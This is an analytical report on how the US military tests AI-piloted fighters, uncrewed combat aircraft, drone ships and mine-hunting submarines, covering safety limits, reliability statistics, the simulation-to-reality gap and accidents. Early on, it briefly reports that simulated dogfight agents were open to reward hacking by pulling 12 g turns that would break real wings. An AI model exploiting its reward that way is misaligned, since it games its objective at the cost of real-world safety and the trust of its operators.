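DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme started with dogfights, which are fights between aircraft within sight of each other. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that human pilots have to master the same basic manoeuvres before they move on to harder missions. The paper describes an agent made of several policies, each trained for one part of a fight, with software that switches between them. This agent competed in a 2020 contest in which eight teams' agents flew simulated F-16s. The winning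 agent then beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulation.

Developers trained the agents for the real aircraft mainly by reinforcement learning. ACE's programme manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, said the agents learned from "billions" of simulations, not from records of human fights (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*). In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the developers, describes a league in which its best agents faced increasingly capable opponents in millions of simulated fights a day. Varied opponents help because an agent that always fights the same one may learn only to exploit that opponent's habits.

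At first the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, which encouraged reward hacking. A jet flying at 200 metres a second has a turning radius of about 456 metres at 9 g, the usual limit for an F-16, and 341 metres at 12 g. An agent that could turn at 12 g in the simulator would get behind most opponents, but the same turn might break the wings of a real aircraft. The team added structural limits before the live flights.

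### What happened on the 21 flights?

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, AI agents from four developers flew it from Edwards Air Force Base in California, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations. DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft first but skipped that phase to save a year or more.

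The agents worked inside what a Lockheed Martin engineer called a "sandbox" in the flight controls. "Safety trips" limited how the aircraft could fly and helped it avoid collisions, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. The conditions for stopping a fight included flying below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft, according to Shield AI. Safety pilots on board could also disconnect the agent.

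Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights (Kohler, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, 2024). They sometimes loaded changes while the jet was waiting to take off, and the crew could switch between versions of an agent in flight (Defense One, *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, 2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory says the safety trips made these frequent changes possible, because a retrained agent could fly again within hours without creating a new airworthiness problem.

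Changing the agents quickly helps testers find and fix faults, but it makes the flights hard to use as statistical evidence. If one unchanged agent had completed 21 independent flights without a failure, testers could claim with 90 per cent confidence that it was at least about 90 per cent reliable. The testers flew many versions of several agents, so the evidence for any one version is weaker. Each flight included many test points, but these were not independent because they shared the same weather, crew and aircraft.

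In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking, and finally flew nose to nose with the other jet. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. (DoD counts 21 flights up to and including that month, while Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 before the dogfights.)

### What did the dogfights show?

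The agents broke none of the training rules that human pilots follow in mock combat, and the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. That is an achievement, because people die in dogfight practice. The team had no approved method to follow. Col. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned software for flight-critical systems. The team instead trained and tested the agents for compliance with written rules on collisions, weapons and safe lines of fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

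Officials have not said who won, citing national security. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said in December 2023 that AI won "routinely" in DARPA work on crewed and uncrewed fighters, but he did not say whether he meant simulations or live flights. Shield AI's president claimed in 2024 that its agent won 99.9 per cent of its fights. Supporting that figure with 95 per cent confidence would take 2,995 wins in a row. Only a simulator could realistically provide that many fights, and the opponents would also have to resemble real enemies.

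Even a published score would leave out much of air combat. The agent did not have to find its opponent, because the other aircraft transmitted its position and movements. This data came to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data a second. Search adds that the X-62A had not dealt with uncooperative opponents or enemy interference with its sensors. In combat, a radar warning receiver may report threats that don't exist, and an infrared camera may lose a target that has little contrast with the sky. The dogfights therefore tested flying and tactics but hardly tested identification.

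The unused switch is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the jets were closing at 1,200 miles an hour, they were 1.1 seconds apart at 2,000 feet. Kendall said the best pilots need a few tenths of a second to do anything, and the aircraft then needs time to respond. A safety pilot could have prevented a slow descent towards the ground, but perhaps not a sudden turn into the other jet. The height limit gave far more time, since an aircraft diving straight down at 300 metres a second takes 10 seconds to fall 10,000 feet.

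Kendall used the same reaction times to argue that a person who has to approve each action, or who tries to intervene, will lose the fight. If he is right, a safety pilot who provides good protection during a test would provide little in combat. The X-62A's crew could stop a fight whenever they had doubts, losing only a test point. A pilot who did that in a war might be shot down, so commanders would need evidence of how the agent behaves when nobody interrupts it.

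### The gap between simulation and flight

A simulator always gets some of the physics wrong, and an agent may come to depend on those errors. During early X-62A flights, pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They noticed because they were in the cockpit and knew what a good approach feels like. They suggested a rule of thumb that linked closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to the training. Shield AI says precision and safety improved in the next tests.

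Developers commonly try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality with domain randomisation, which means changing the simulator's physics at random during training. If they estimate that a drone weighs 1,000 grams and use 30 per cent randomisation, the agent trains on drones weighing from 700 to 1,300 grams. The agent then can't rely on one exact weight, and the real drone's weight should fall within that range.

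*One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) tested how randomisation during training in simulation affects the flight of small racing drones. Agents trained with 10 per cent randomisation flew best. Those trained with 30 per cent still completed the course, but more slowly. Without any randomisation, the real drone failed to pass through the gates. Developers therefore have to trade speed against reliability, and they can't find the best setting from the simulator alone. Each agent made only three 12-second flights on each drone, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

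The method has also worked on the X-62A. In a 2025 project called Have Remy, Lockheed Martin and students at the Test Pilot School trained agents to dodge missiles in simplified, randomised simulations. They chose at least five agents from dozens and flew them about six times against simulated missiles. Participants told Aerospace America that the skills transferred to the real jet. The team did not try to measure how often the agents escaped, because some of the missiles were impossible to avoid.

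Randomising the physics doesn't help if the problem is an input that nobody varied. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent that controlled a small aircraft and received the time since the start of each engagement as an input. On real flights the software ran continuously, so the clock kept counting while a human operator switched the agent's control on and off. If the simulated engagements had lasted up to a minute, for example, an agent switched on after ten minutes would have received a number ten times larger than any in its training. The aircraft behaved unpredictably until the team removed the input, which had never helped the agent.

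The same aircraft swung its nose from side to side even in level flight, both in the simulator and in real flight. The researchers suspected that the agent did this to judge distance better with its noisy camera, but the swinging continued when they simulated a perfect camera. They then considered whether the agent was using the movement as an air brake. Such behavior may be harmless, but testers can't predict when it will matter if they don't know what causes it.

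### Several aircraft, out of sight

The X-62A is a single, heavily modified aircraft. To get more test aircraft, the Air Force is converting F-16s from its ordinary fleet under a programme called VENOM. In 2024, it planned to convert six. The modified jets began flying at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in June 2026, and an AI agent first controlled one in July, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). DARPA (2026) says that the conversion kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and that the pilot can take back control with a switch.

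DARPA will use these aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which focuses on combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. Lt. Col. Patrick Highland, who manages AIR, says in Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* that the flights will progress from one aircraft to several. Testing will become harder as aircraft are added, because a group of n aircraft has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could collide or miscommunicate. Two aircraft form one pair, and eight form 28. If each agent adapts to the others' movements, a small change to one can alter what the whole group does.

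At longer distances, people have more time but less information. Two fighters 60 kilometres apart and closing at 600 metres a second will meet in 100 seconds, which may be long enough for a pilot to question a target. But the pilot can't see the other aircraft and depends on radar tracks, data links and perhaps a symbol on a screen, much as the Patriot crew did before they fired on the Tornado.

The X-62A has begun to use real sensors, which fills an important gap left by the 2023 dogfights. Ryan (2026) reports in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* that by August 2026 the aircraft had used its own infrared data to guide itself into position against a T-38, a crewed training jet. Edwards is also upgrading the X-62A so that researchers can combine several types of operational sensor (Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*).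 But following a T-38 is a different task from distinguishing enemy aircraft from friendly ones.

### The uncrewed fighters the Air Force is buying

When no pilot is on board, testers have to rely on empty airspace, remote control and written safety limits. In July 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory tested machine-learning agents on the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, which they flew for three hours near Eglin. Engineers had first tried the agents in simulators and on the X-62A.

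The Air Force's main programme of this kind is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics for the YFQ-42A Vengeance and to Anduril for the YFQ-44A Fury. Six other companies will compete to develop the autonomy software (Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and eventually 1,000. Up to six designs could go forward in a second round, whose concept phase may end by May 2027 (Novelly (2026), in *Up to six designs could move ahead*).

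The makers test their own aircraft first. Edwards Air Force Base then evaluates them independently, and an experimental unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada assesses them for combat use, according to Aerotech News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025). These stages increasingly overlap. When the Nellis unit ran an exercise at nearby Creech in summer 2026, the Air Force's operational testers observed it under a faster process. Their commander said such exercises could supply data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process" (MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*). This gives testers earlier evidence from ordinary users, but a unit learning to use an aircraft will not necessarily look for the conditions in which it fails.

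In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad orders in flight, and the aircraft's onboard software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks (ExecutiveGov, *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*). A YFQ-42A later fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The shot is evidence that the aircraft can release a missile safely, but not that it can find and identify a real opponent.

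A harder test was due in December at Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida. CCAs were to join F-16s, F-22s and F-35s in the programme's first live demonstration of a complete attack, from finding a threat to engaging it, with a person authorising the use of force (La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026)). Two CCAs of each type flew there from Creech. UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida* reports that an officer from the Nellis unit said in September that CCAs had not yet taken part in a real large-force exercise. The Air Force thus ordered production about six months before it planned to test how the aircraft work in a large force. It can still change the software after the test, but it will already have committed to the airframes.

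### The crash in April 2026

A YFQ-42A was lost in a crash shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics traced the accident to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and changed the software before flights resumed (Ryan, *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*). The company's president said the fault came from a new high-performance autopilot designed for this aircraft (Aviation Week, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*).

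Machine learning is not the cause in either explanation, so the crash is poor evidence about the dangers of AI pilots. It does show that an uncrewed fighter can fail at basic flying, even though autopilots are more than a century old. Engineers could trace the fault to one calculation and correct it. As with Patriot, that would have been harder with software produced by machine learning. All these details come from the manufacturer, which has an interest in presenting the problem as solved.

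### How much of the software is learned?

The Air Force describes the CCAs as semi-autonomous, a term that can apply to software with or without machine learning. For example, a program ordered to "patrol this area" can plan a route using rules written by engineers. Shield AI's software has flown on a CCA, according to an article reposted in the Instapundit blog post *SKYNET SMILES*. The company says it uses reinforcement learning "where appropriate", so its CCA software could contain a learned dogfighting policy, a small learned component or no learned component.

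| Aircraft | What is known to be learned | Who can take over | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A | Flying and dogfight tactics; missile evasion | Safety pilot on board | Testing with real sensors, 2026 |
| VENOM F-16s | Flying, by AI agents | Pilot on board, with a switch | First AI-controlled flights in July 2026 |
| XQ-58A | Flying and a tactical task in one test | People on the ground | AI agents flew it in July 2023 |
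| YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A | No public breakdown | Crewed fighter or ground station gives orders | In production; large exercise planned for December 2026 |

DARPA expects its work on the F-16s to benefit the CCAs, and Kendall said ACE's success influenced his decision to go ahead with them. Some CCA software will therefore probably be learned eventually, but this isn't evidence that the aircraft ordered in June depend on learned software.

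### One aircraft, several suppliers

The Air Force wants to be able to move autonomy software easily between aircraft. Both CCAs use government-owned interfaces, and software from Collins and Shield AI has been integrated on the aircraft, according to the article on Instapundit. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the fighter portfolio, said this proves that the service is not tied to one supplier. Competition may well produce better software, and the Air Force could replace a faulty program without replacing its aircraft.

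It also multiplies the number of systems that testers have to check. If six companies' programs all run on both aircraft, there are 12 combinations. If each company updates its program four times a year, there are 48 a year, and testing each one 22 times would take 1,056 flights. Testers could reduce that number by showing that old results still apply, but meeting an interface standard doesn't show this, because the standard only ensures that two pieces of software can exchange data. Golden Horde's glide bombs missed their new target because of a fault in a connection of this kind.

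A policy may also depend on the aircraft it learned to fly. In *BVR Sim* (2026), researchers trained a policy on a simulated F-16 and then had it fly four other fighters against an opponent that followed fixed rules. It won 45.5 per cent of fights when they adjusted the lower-level flight controller to each aircraft, and 13.2 per cent when they kept the F-16's settings. The difference suggests that much of the problem lay in the controller and that engineers can deal with it. A supplier's results on the Vengeance are therefore not enough to predict how its software will fly the Fury. If the combined system fails, the aircraft's maker and the software's supplier may each have evidence that its own part worked.

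### Flying beside people

CCAs will fly alongside crewed fighters, so a mistake could kill the people they are supposed to protect. If a drone flying 150 metres to the side of an F-22 suddenly turned towards it at 5 g, the drone would cover the distance in about 2.5 seconds. Filters that enforce written limits on separation can prevent some collisions, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flying such filters on an F-16. But limits that are too wide would stop the aircraft from flying in formation or fighting close together.

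The human pilot also has to anticipate what the drone will do. In one Have Remy flight, an agent that needed to turn left rolled right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The manoeuvre broke no stated safety rule, but few pilots would have expected it, so one flying alongside might have turned the wrong way to avoid the jet. Valpiani defined trust in ACE as an agent's compliance with well-established norms while achieving its objective. Compliance is relatively easy to measure, but an agent can comply with every norm and still be hard to predict.

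Testers could measure how predictable an agent is by pausing a simulated fight and asking pilots what it will do next. DARPA has also recorded pilots' physical responses in small jets flown by an agent, to find out how much they trusted it. But pilots may trust an agent that doesn't deserve it, so it is more useful to measure whether they worry in the situations where the agent fails.

### Small attack drones and long flights

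Some small attack drones can finish an attack after losing their radio link. The operator marks a target on the video, and software finds the same object in each new frame and steers towards it. If jamming cuts the link when a drone flying at 30 metres a second is 600 metres away, the software has control for the last 20 seconds. Engineers can write a tracker that compares patches of pixels, or train one that recognises vehicles. Either may follow the wrong truck if the target passes behind trees and a similar truck comes out on the other side. The weapon would normally count as semi-autonomous under DoD's definition because the operator chose the target, but it could still hit the second truck.

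Drones' low prices make this failure easier to test than a missile's failures. If a drone costs $2,000, the 299 trials needed to show 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence would use about $600,000 worth of drones, less than an eighth of the price of one LRASM. Testers could fly drones without warheads at remote-controlled trucks, cut the link, and count how often the software switches to the wrong truck. They would have to vary the trees, the traffic and the moment when the link fails.

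Long-endurance surveillance aircraft, such as the MQ-9, rely less on learned flying software. They mostly follow planned routes or a remote crew's commands, and can follow a written procedure to return if they lose their link. Their best-documented use of machine learning is to search video for objects, as Smart Sensor does. Their long flights make them harder to test, because a two-hour test flight cannot reveal a fault that appears only after 20 hours. Navigation errors, for example, can build up over time. Inertial navigation without GPS typically drifts by 0.8 nautical miles an hour, which would put an aircraft about 19 nautical miles, or 36 kilometres, from its estimated position after a day. Map matching could correct this error, as it does in a cruise missile.

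## Can uncrewed ships and submarines be trusted for weeks alone?

Uncrewed ships have crossed oceans with little human help, but the published evidence falls far short of showing that the Navy could safely leave one alone for two months. Even showing that 95 per cent of 60-day missions end without a critical failure would take more than seven years of sailing without one. The Navy has nevertheless ordered 30 medium-sized uncrewed ships, with the first due by the end of September 2027. Underwater vehicles are even harder to assure, because radio barely works under water and nobody can supervise them closely. They also often have to rely on poor sonar images and rough estimates of their position.

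### What the crew would have done

A crew keeps a lookout, applies the collision rules, navigates, repairs faults, watches the fuel and decides when to ask for help. On an uncrewed vessel, software or spare equipment has to do all of this. The table shows how engineers commonly divide the work between machine learning and written rules, though suppliers may divide it differently and seldom publish the details.

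| Task | Usual method | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving traffic | Written procedures track radar echoes; a learned classifier labels camera images | The classifier labels a trawler a cargo ship |
| Following collision rules | Mostly written rules | The software applies the rule for the wrong kind of vessel |
| Navigating | Satellite fixes, charts and written route planning | Jamming shifts the ship's estimated position onto the safe side of a reef |
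| Managing faults and fuel | Written limits, sometimes with a learned model that predicts breakdowns | A filter clogs and nobody is there to clean it |
| Stopping or calling home | Written conditions | The ship stops in a busy channel |

Recognising traffic is the task that most needs machine learning, and it is a known weak point. UxSAI's *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems* (2025), a request for better software to recognise objects at sea, says that computer vision "rarely performs as intended". It mentions missed and mislabelled objects and the difficulty of obtaining training data. The criticism is unusually blunt, even though anyone requesting a better product has reason to dwell on the faults of existing ones.

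Fuel limits how long a ship can stay out. Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Navy asked for ships that could carry 25 tons for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots. That voyage takes 100 hours, or about four days. As a rough rule, the power a hull needs rises with the cube of its speed, so a ship that slowed to 10 knots would burn about a sixteenth as much fuel an hour and could stay out for about 65 days. The real figure would be lower, because sensors and computers need electricity at any speed. The software therefore has to balance arriving on time against keeping enough fuel to get home, and a storm can force it to change the plan mid-voyage.

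Stopping is less safe at sea than on land. A driverless car can often pull over, but a ship that stops its engines drifts. At 1 knot it moves 24 nautical miles a day, perhaps into a shipping lane or another country's waters.

### The right rule for the wrong boat

Ships avoid one another by following the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea. Engineers can write much of this as ordinary software. Let r be another vessel's position relative to the uncrewed ship, and v its velocity relative to the ship. If neither changes course or speed, they will be closest after a time

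t = −(r · v) / (v · v)

and the distance between them will then be |r + vt|.

Suppose the uncrewed ship is heading north at 10 knots, and another vessel, 3 nautical miles to the west and 3 to the north, is heading east at 10 knots. With east and north as positive, r is (−3, 3) and v is (10, −10). Then r · v is −60 and v · v is 200, so t is 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes. The distance at that time is zero, so the two will collide.

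The software now has to decide which vessel gives way. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep clear. Here the other vessel must keep clear, so the uncrewed ship should hold its course. But power-driven vessels must also keep clear of a vessel whose fishing gear limits its ability to manoeuvre. If the other vessel is a trawler with its nets out, the uncrewed ship has to turn.

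If the classifier labels the trawler a cargo ship, the software concludes that the trawler must give way. It correctly applies the rule for cargo ships and keeps going, while the trawler's skipper expects the uncrewed ship to turn. The regulations eventually require a ship with right of way to act if the other vessel doesn't, so good software would still try to avoid a collision, but with less time and room. Tests that gave the software correct labels would not reveal this problem.

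Other parts of the regulations are hard to write as software because they rely on the "ordinary practice of seamen". The Navy also cannot simply adopt a civilian pass mark. The International Maritime Organization's safety code for autonomous ships is voluntary, sets goals and covers international cargo ships, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned Autonomous and Remote Control Operations*.

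### How far have surface ships gone?

Sea Hunter, a 132-foot ship that began as a DARPA project, had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back by early 2019. Its builder, Leidos, said the ship had no crew, but people from an escort vessel briefly boarded it to check its electrical and propulsion systems. The voyage was good evidence that the software could navigate open ocean, but weaker evidence that the machinery could run without people.

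The Pentagon's Overlord project converted commercial supply vessels. One sailed more than 4,700 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California in 2020, and another sailed 4,421 in 2021. The Pentagon said the first was in autonomous mode for 97 per cent of the way and the second for 98 per cent. The second ship's remaining 2 per cent, about 88 nautical miles, could be one planned takeover near a port or 88 emergencies of a mile each. A count of interventions, with the reason for each, would be more informative than the percentage. People are also most likely to take over in crowded water, where mistakes are most dangerous.

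DARPA designed its newer ship, the 180-foot Defiant, never to have people on board at sea. That saves the space and weight of bunks, passageways and a bridge. It also means an escort can't send a mechanic across, so the ship needs backup equipment that can take over automatically.

Smaller boats can already last for weeks at sea. In September 2025 the solar-powered Lightfish reached Portugal from South Carolina, in what NIWC Atlantic, a Navy engineering centre, calls the fastest known Atlantic crossing by an uncrewed surface vessel. The centre's staff monitored it around the clock. A slow, light boat is also much less dangerous to others than a warship carrying containers of weapons.

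The Navy's main current programme is the Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV). In September 2026 the Navy ordered ten ships each from Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Saronic Technologies, at an average of $40 million a ship. The order is a big step for the Navy, which has "persistently struggled" to build up fleets of larger uncrewed ships (Trevithick, 2026, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*). Each ship must carry at least two 40-foot containers, which could hold sensors, repair equipment or other cargo (Collins, 2026, *All About the Navy's MUSV*).

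Before the order, the three companies completed sea tests of whether their vessels could perceive their surroundings, follow the collision regulations and complete a "long-duration mission", according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*. The tests covered the right subjects, but their results mean little without knowing how many hours they lasted, how many vessels each ship met and how often a person intervened. A second phase of testing, for further suppliers, drops the requirements for high speed and refuelling at sea because the programme's acting head wants more companies to be able to compete. A slower ship doesn't necessarily make worse decisions, but one that can't refuel at sea will have to return to port sooner.

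GAO reported in July 2026 that the programme is not developing its own software and will initially rely on commercial products. Huntington Ingalls will use its own Odyssey software. If the other two companies use different software, testers will need separate evidence for each product. GAO also found that the Navy had dropped a larger uncrewed ship because earlier prototypes showed that the medium ones were more capable than it had expected. That is encouraging, although a ship capable of many missions may still need frequent help.

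### What caused the 2025 accidents?

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A preliminary Navy investigation found that an "inadvertent command" had started the engine, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy did not say whether the command came from a person or from a technical fault.

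Weeks later, a drone boat stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the two boats. According to its sources, BlackSea had also built the vessel in the June accident.

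One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both companies declined to comment, so this explanation depends on a single anonymous source. L3Harris supplied some of the control software. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth almost $20 million, though the pause doesn't establish that the company was at fault.

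Neither explanation mentions machine learning. In the July accident, the moving boat may have failed to detect the stalled one, detected it but chosen the wrong manoeuvre, or never received a command to stop. The fixes would be more training images, a corrected rule or a better connection, respectively, but the public accounts don't show which was needed. If the anonymous source is right, the problem resembles the one in the Golden Horde bombs, whose decision software failed to pass new commands to the navigation system.

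People were watching both tests, but a single command still capsized a boat, and officials already dealing with one stalled vessel did not stop another from hitting it. A vessel on a long mission will depend on radio commands sent from much farther away, which an enemy will have a reason to forge. The medium-ship programme's cybersecurity plans were still in draft in early 2026. Officials told GAO that they expected approval by January 2028, several months after the first ships are due.

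### Seven years of clean sailing

Suppose the Navy wants a ship to complete 95 per cent of its 60-day missions without a critical failure, meaning one that ends the mission or endangers others. If the ship averages λ critical failures an hour, and that rate never changes, it will complete a mission of t hours with probability e^(−λt). Sixty days is 1,440 hours, so

e^(−1,440λ) = 0.95

λ = −ln(0.95) / 1,440 ≈ 0.0000356

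That allows one critical failure per 28,000 hours, or about one every 3.2 years of continuous sailing. To show this with 90 per cent confidence, testers need 45 missions without a failure by the trial-counting formula, totalling 2,700 days, or 7.4 years. If the plan allows one failure, they need 77 missions, or more than 12 years.

A fleet makes this more practical. Ten identical ships could complete 45 missions in five rounds, which would take 300 days plus time in port. The Navy could therefore test each of its three new designs in a year or two, if it used the ships mainly for testing and left their software unchanged. But missions run in the same weather with the same software would not count as 45 independent trials.

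Short trials are a poor substitute for long ones. A ship that averages one critical failure every 60 days will complete a three-day trial 95 per cent of the time, but a 60-day mission only 37 per cent of the time.

Adding up many short missions can show how reliable a ship will be on a long one only if the failure rate stays constant. But seals wear, filters clog and salt builds up. Suppose the failure rate instead rises in proportion to the time since the last maintenance, and 5 per cent of 60-day missions still fail. Then only about 0.14 per cent of ten-day missions would fail. The ship would have a 68 per cent chance of completing 270 ten-day missions without a failure, but only a 10 per cent chance of completing 45 missions of 60 days, although both programmes contain 2,700 days of sailing.

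### Broken pumps and bad decisions

Hours at sea are a sensible measure of reliability for pumps and generators, but not for perception or decision-making, where errors depend more on what the ship meets. On a quiet route with two other vessels to avoid each day, a 60-day mission includes 120 encounters. For 95 per cent of missions to pass without a serious error, the software can make at most one such error in about 2,300 encounters. With 50 encounters a day, the limit falls to one in about 58,000. A thousand hours without a serious error in the empty Pacific are therefore weak evidence of how the same ship would perform in the busy waters near Singapore.

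The remedies also differ. If one generator fails on 5 per cent of missions, adding an equally reliable one that fails independently leaves a 0.25 per cent chance of losing both. A second copy of a classifier would not help, because it would make the same mistake about the same trawler. A different sensor, such as radar alongside a camera, might help, although fog or heavy rain could weaken both.

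A failing pump usually gives some warning, such as rising temperature or vibration, and engineers can write a rule that sends the ship home early. A classifier, however, may mislabel a boat with high confidence, and the ship may still pass safely by luck. A log that records only collisions and breakdowns would not show the error. To find these near misses, testers need recordings of what the ship perceived and people to review them. If a ship has 50 encounters a day and each takes two minutes to review, a 60-day mission would require 100 hours of work.

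### Orca and the software the Navy could not see

Orca is an uncrewed submarine about the size of a railway carriage. The Navy started developing the prototypes in fiscal 2017 to lay mines. It received a test vehicle in December 2023 and the first prototype in September 2025, about five years late, and expects four more by January 2027. GAO attributes the delay to problems with finding materials and building the pressure vessels that protect equipment at depth. Many uncrewed systems have had hardware difficulties like these, separate from any machine learning.

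To save time, the programme used software that Boeing had already written for its Echo Voyager submarine. The Navy told GAO that it had no data rights to this software, could not see how it worked and relied on Boeing to change it. Testers can run the same mission-planning software in simulations, which lets the Navy find some faults before a vehicle enters the water. But even if the software consists entirely of written rules, testers can't read the code to see which conditions its programmers overlooked.

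The Navy plans to buy more data rights from Boeing. A newer Navy project, the Combat Autonomous Maritime Platform, is meant to find and deploy commercially available large underwater vehicles. Its requirements were still in development in January 2026. Buying finished products could avoid another five-year delay, but it could also leave testers with closed software from several suppliers instead of one.

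### Out of contact and unsure of its position

Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity. Even a very low-frequency signal of 10 kilohertz falls to about 37 per cent of its strength every 2.5 metres, and satellite navigation signals barely get below the surface. Sound travels much farther, but at only about 1,500 metres a second. A question to a vehicle 15 kilometres away takes 10 seconds to arrive, and the answer takes another 10. If the sound link carries 1,000 bits a second, a one-megabyte sonar image takes more than two hours to send. A person could approve a short message such as "object found" but could seldom check the sonar image it was based on in time. The transmission might also reveal the vehicle to an enemy.

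A submerged vehicle has to estimate its position from its own movements. If its error grows by 0.5 per cent of the distance travelled, a vehicle moving at 3 knots could be about 670 metres off after a day. It can come up for a satellite fix, but it may encounter other vessels or be detected.

Position errors can cause a vehicle to miss a mine even if its classifier is perfect. The Defense Innovation Unit has requested vehicles that can detect mines on the seabed from 10 metres away, in a search area up to 1 nautical mile square. If the sonar covers 10 metres on each side, the vehicle needs about 93 parallel lanes to search the largest area. That is 172 kilometres of travel, which would take 31 hours at 3 knots. If a current pushes the vehicle 15 metres off course on one lane, it leaves a 15-metre-wide strip unsearched. It may then report the area clear, although its classifier never received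 an image of any mine in that strip.

Sonar images are also scarce and variable. A mine on the seabed often shows up by its acoustic shadow, the patch behind it that the sound doesn't reach. For a sonar at height H above a flat seabed and an object of height h at a horizontal distance R, the shadow's length is

L = hR / (H − h)

With the sonar 10 metres up, an object half a metre high casts a shadow about 1 metre long from 20 metres away and 2 metres long from 40 metres away. Slopes and rocks also change the shadow. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a request for research proposals, gives marine life and varied seabeds as reasons why recognition software performs worse. Developers therefore need examples from many distances and seabeds. Collecting them costs much more than photographing trucks, because each survey requires a ship, a vehicle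 and often a set of dummy mines.

### How a small error becomes a decision

The Department of Defense uses the example of an undersea vehicle to explain the OODA loop ("observe, orient, decide, act"), a model of decision-making. The vehicle observes when its sensors turn sound and movement into data. It orients by comparing the data with its stored picture of the world to work out what an object is and whether it matters. It decides by choosing between goals, such as inspecting an object and saving its battery. It acts by turning, placing a marker or sending a message, which changes what its sensors detect next.

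Suppose the sonar is slightly out of calibration and records a mine 3 metres from its true position, at a spot where an earlier survey recorded a rock. The vehicle's software identifies the mine as the rock. To save energy, the planning software skips a second look, and the vehicle moves to the next lane. The recognition, planning and steering software may each have passed its own tests. The mistake came from a small sensor error, which invalidated the reasonable assumption that an object at the rock's recorded position was the rock.

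DoD's guidebook warns that testers will overestimate a system if they give its components ideal inputs. Parts can also interfere with one another. For example, a vehicle's acoustic communication equipment may disrupt its sonar.

Simulation suits the middle two stages best, because orienting and deciding happen entirely inside the computer. Testers can replay thousands of sonar recordings with added noise, delays and position errors to find out which ones change the vehicle's decision. Observing and acting involve real water, which a simulator may misrepresent. If it gets the echo from soft mud wrong, for example, every simulated decision that follows will start from an unrealistic observation.

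### Project AMMO: from six months to six days

A model trained to find mines in sonar data from one seabed may fail on another. One that works over sand, for example, may struggle over rock or debris. A DIU official told Bloomberg in 2024 that the floor of the Red Sea differs from the floor off Hawaii. To retrain these models faster, DIU and the Navy started Project AMMO in 2022. Five companies supplied tools that monitor a model in use, bring its data back, retrain it and prepare it for the vehicle's small computer. ExecutiveBiz reports that all five later moved from prototypes to production.

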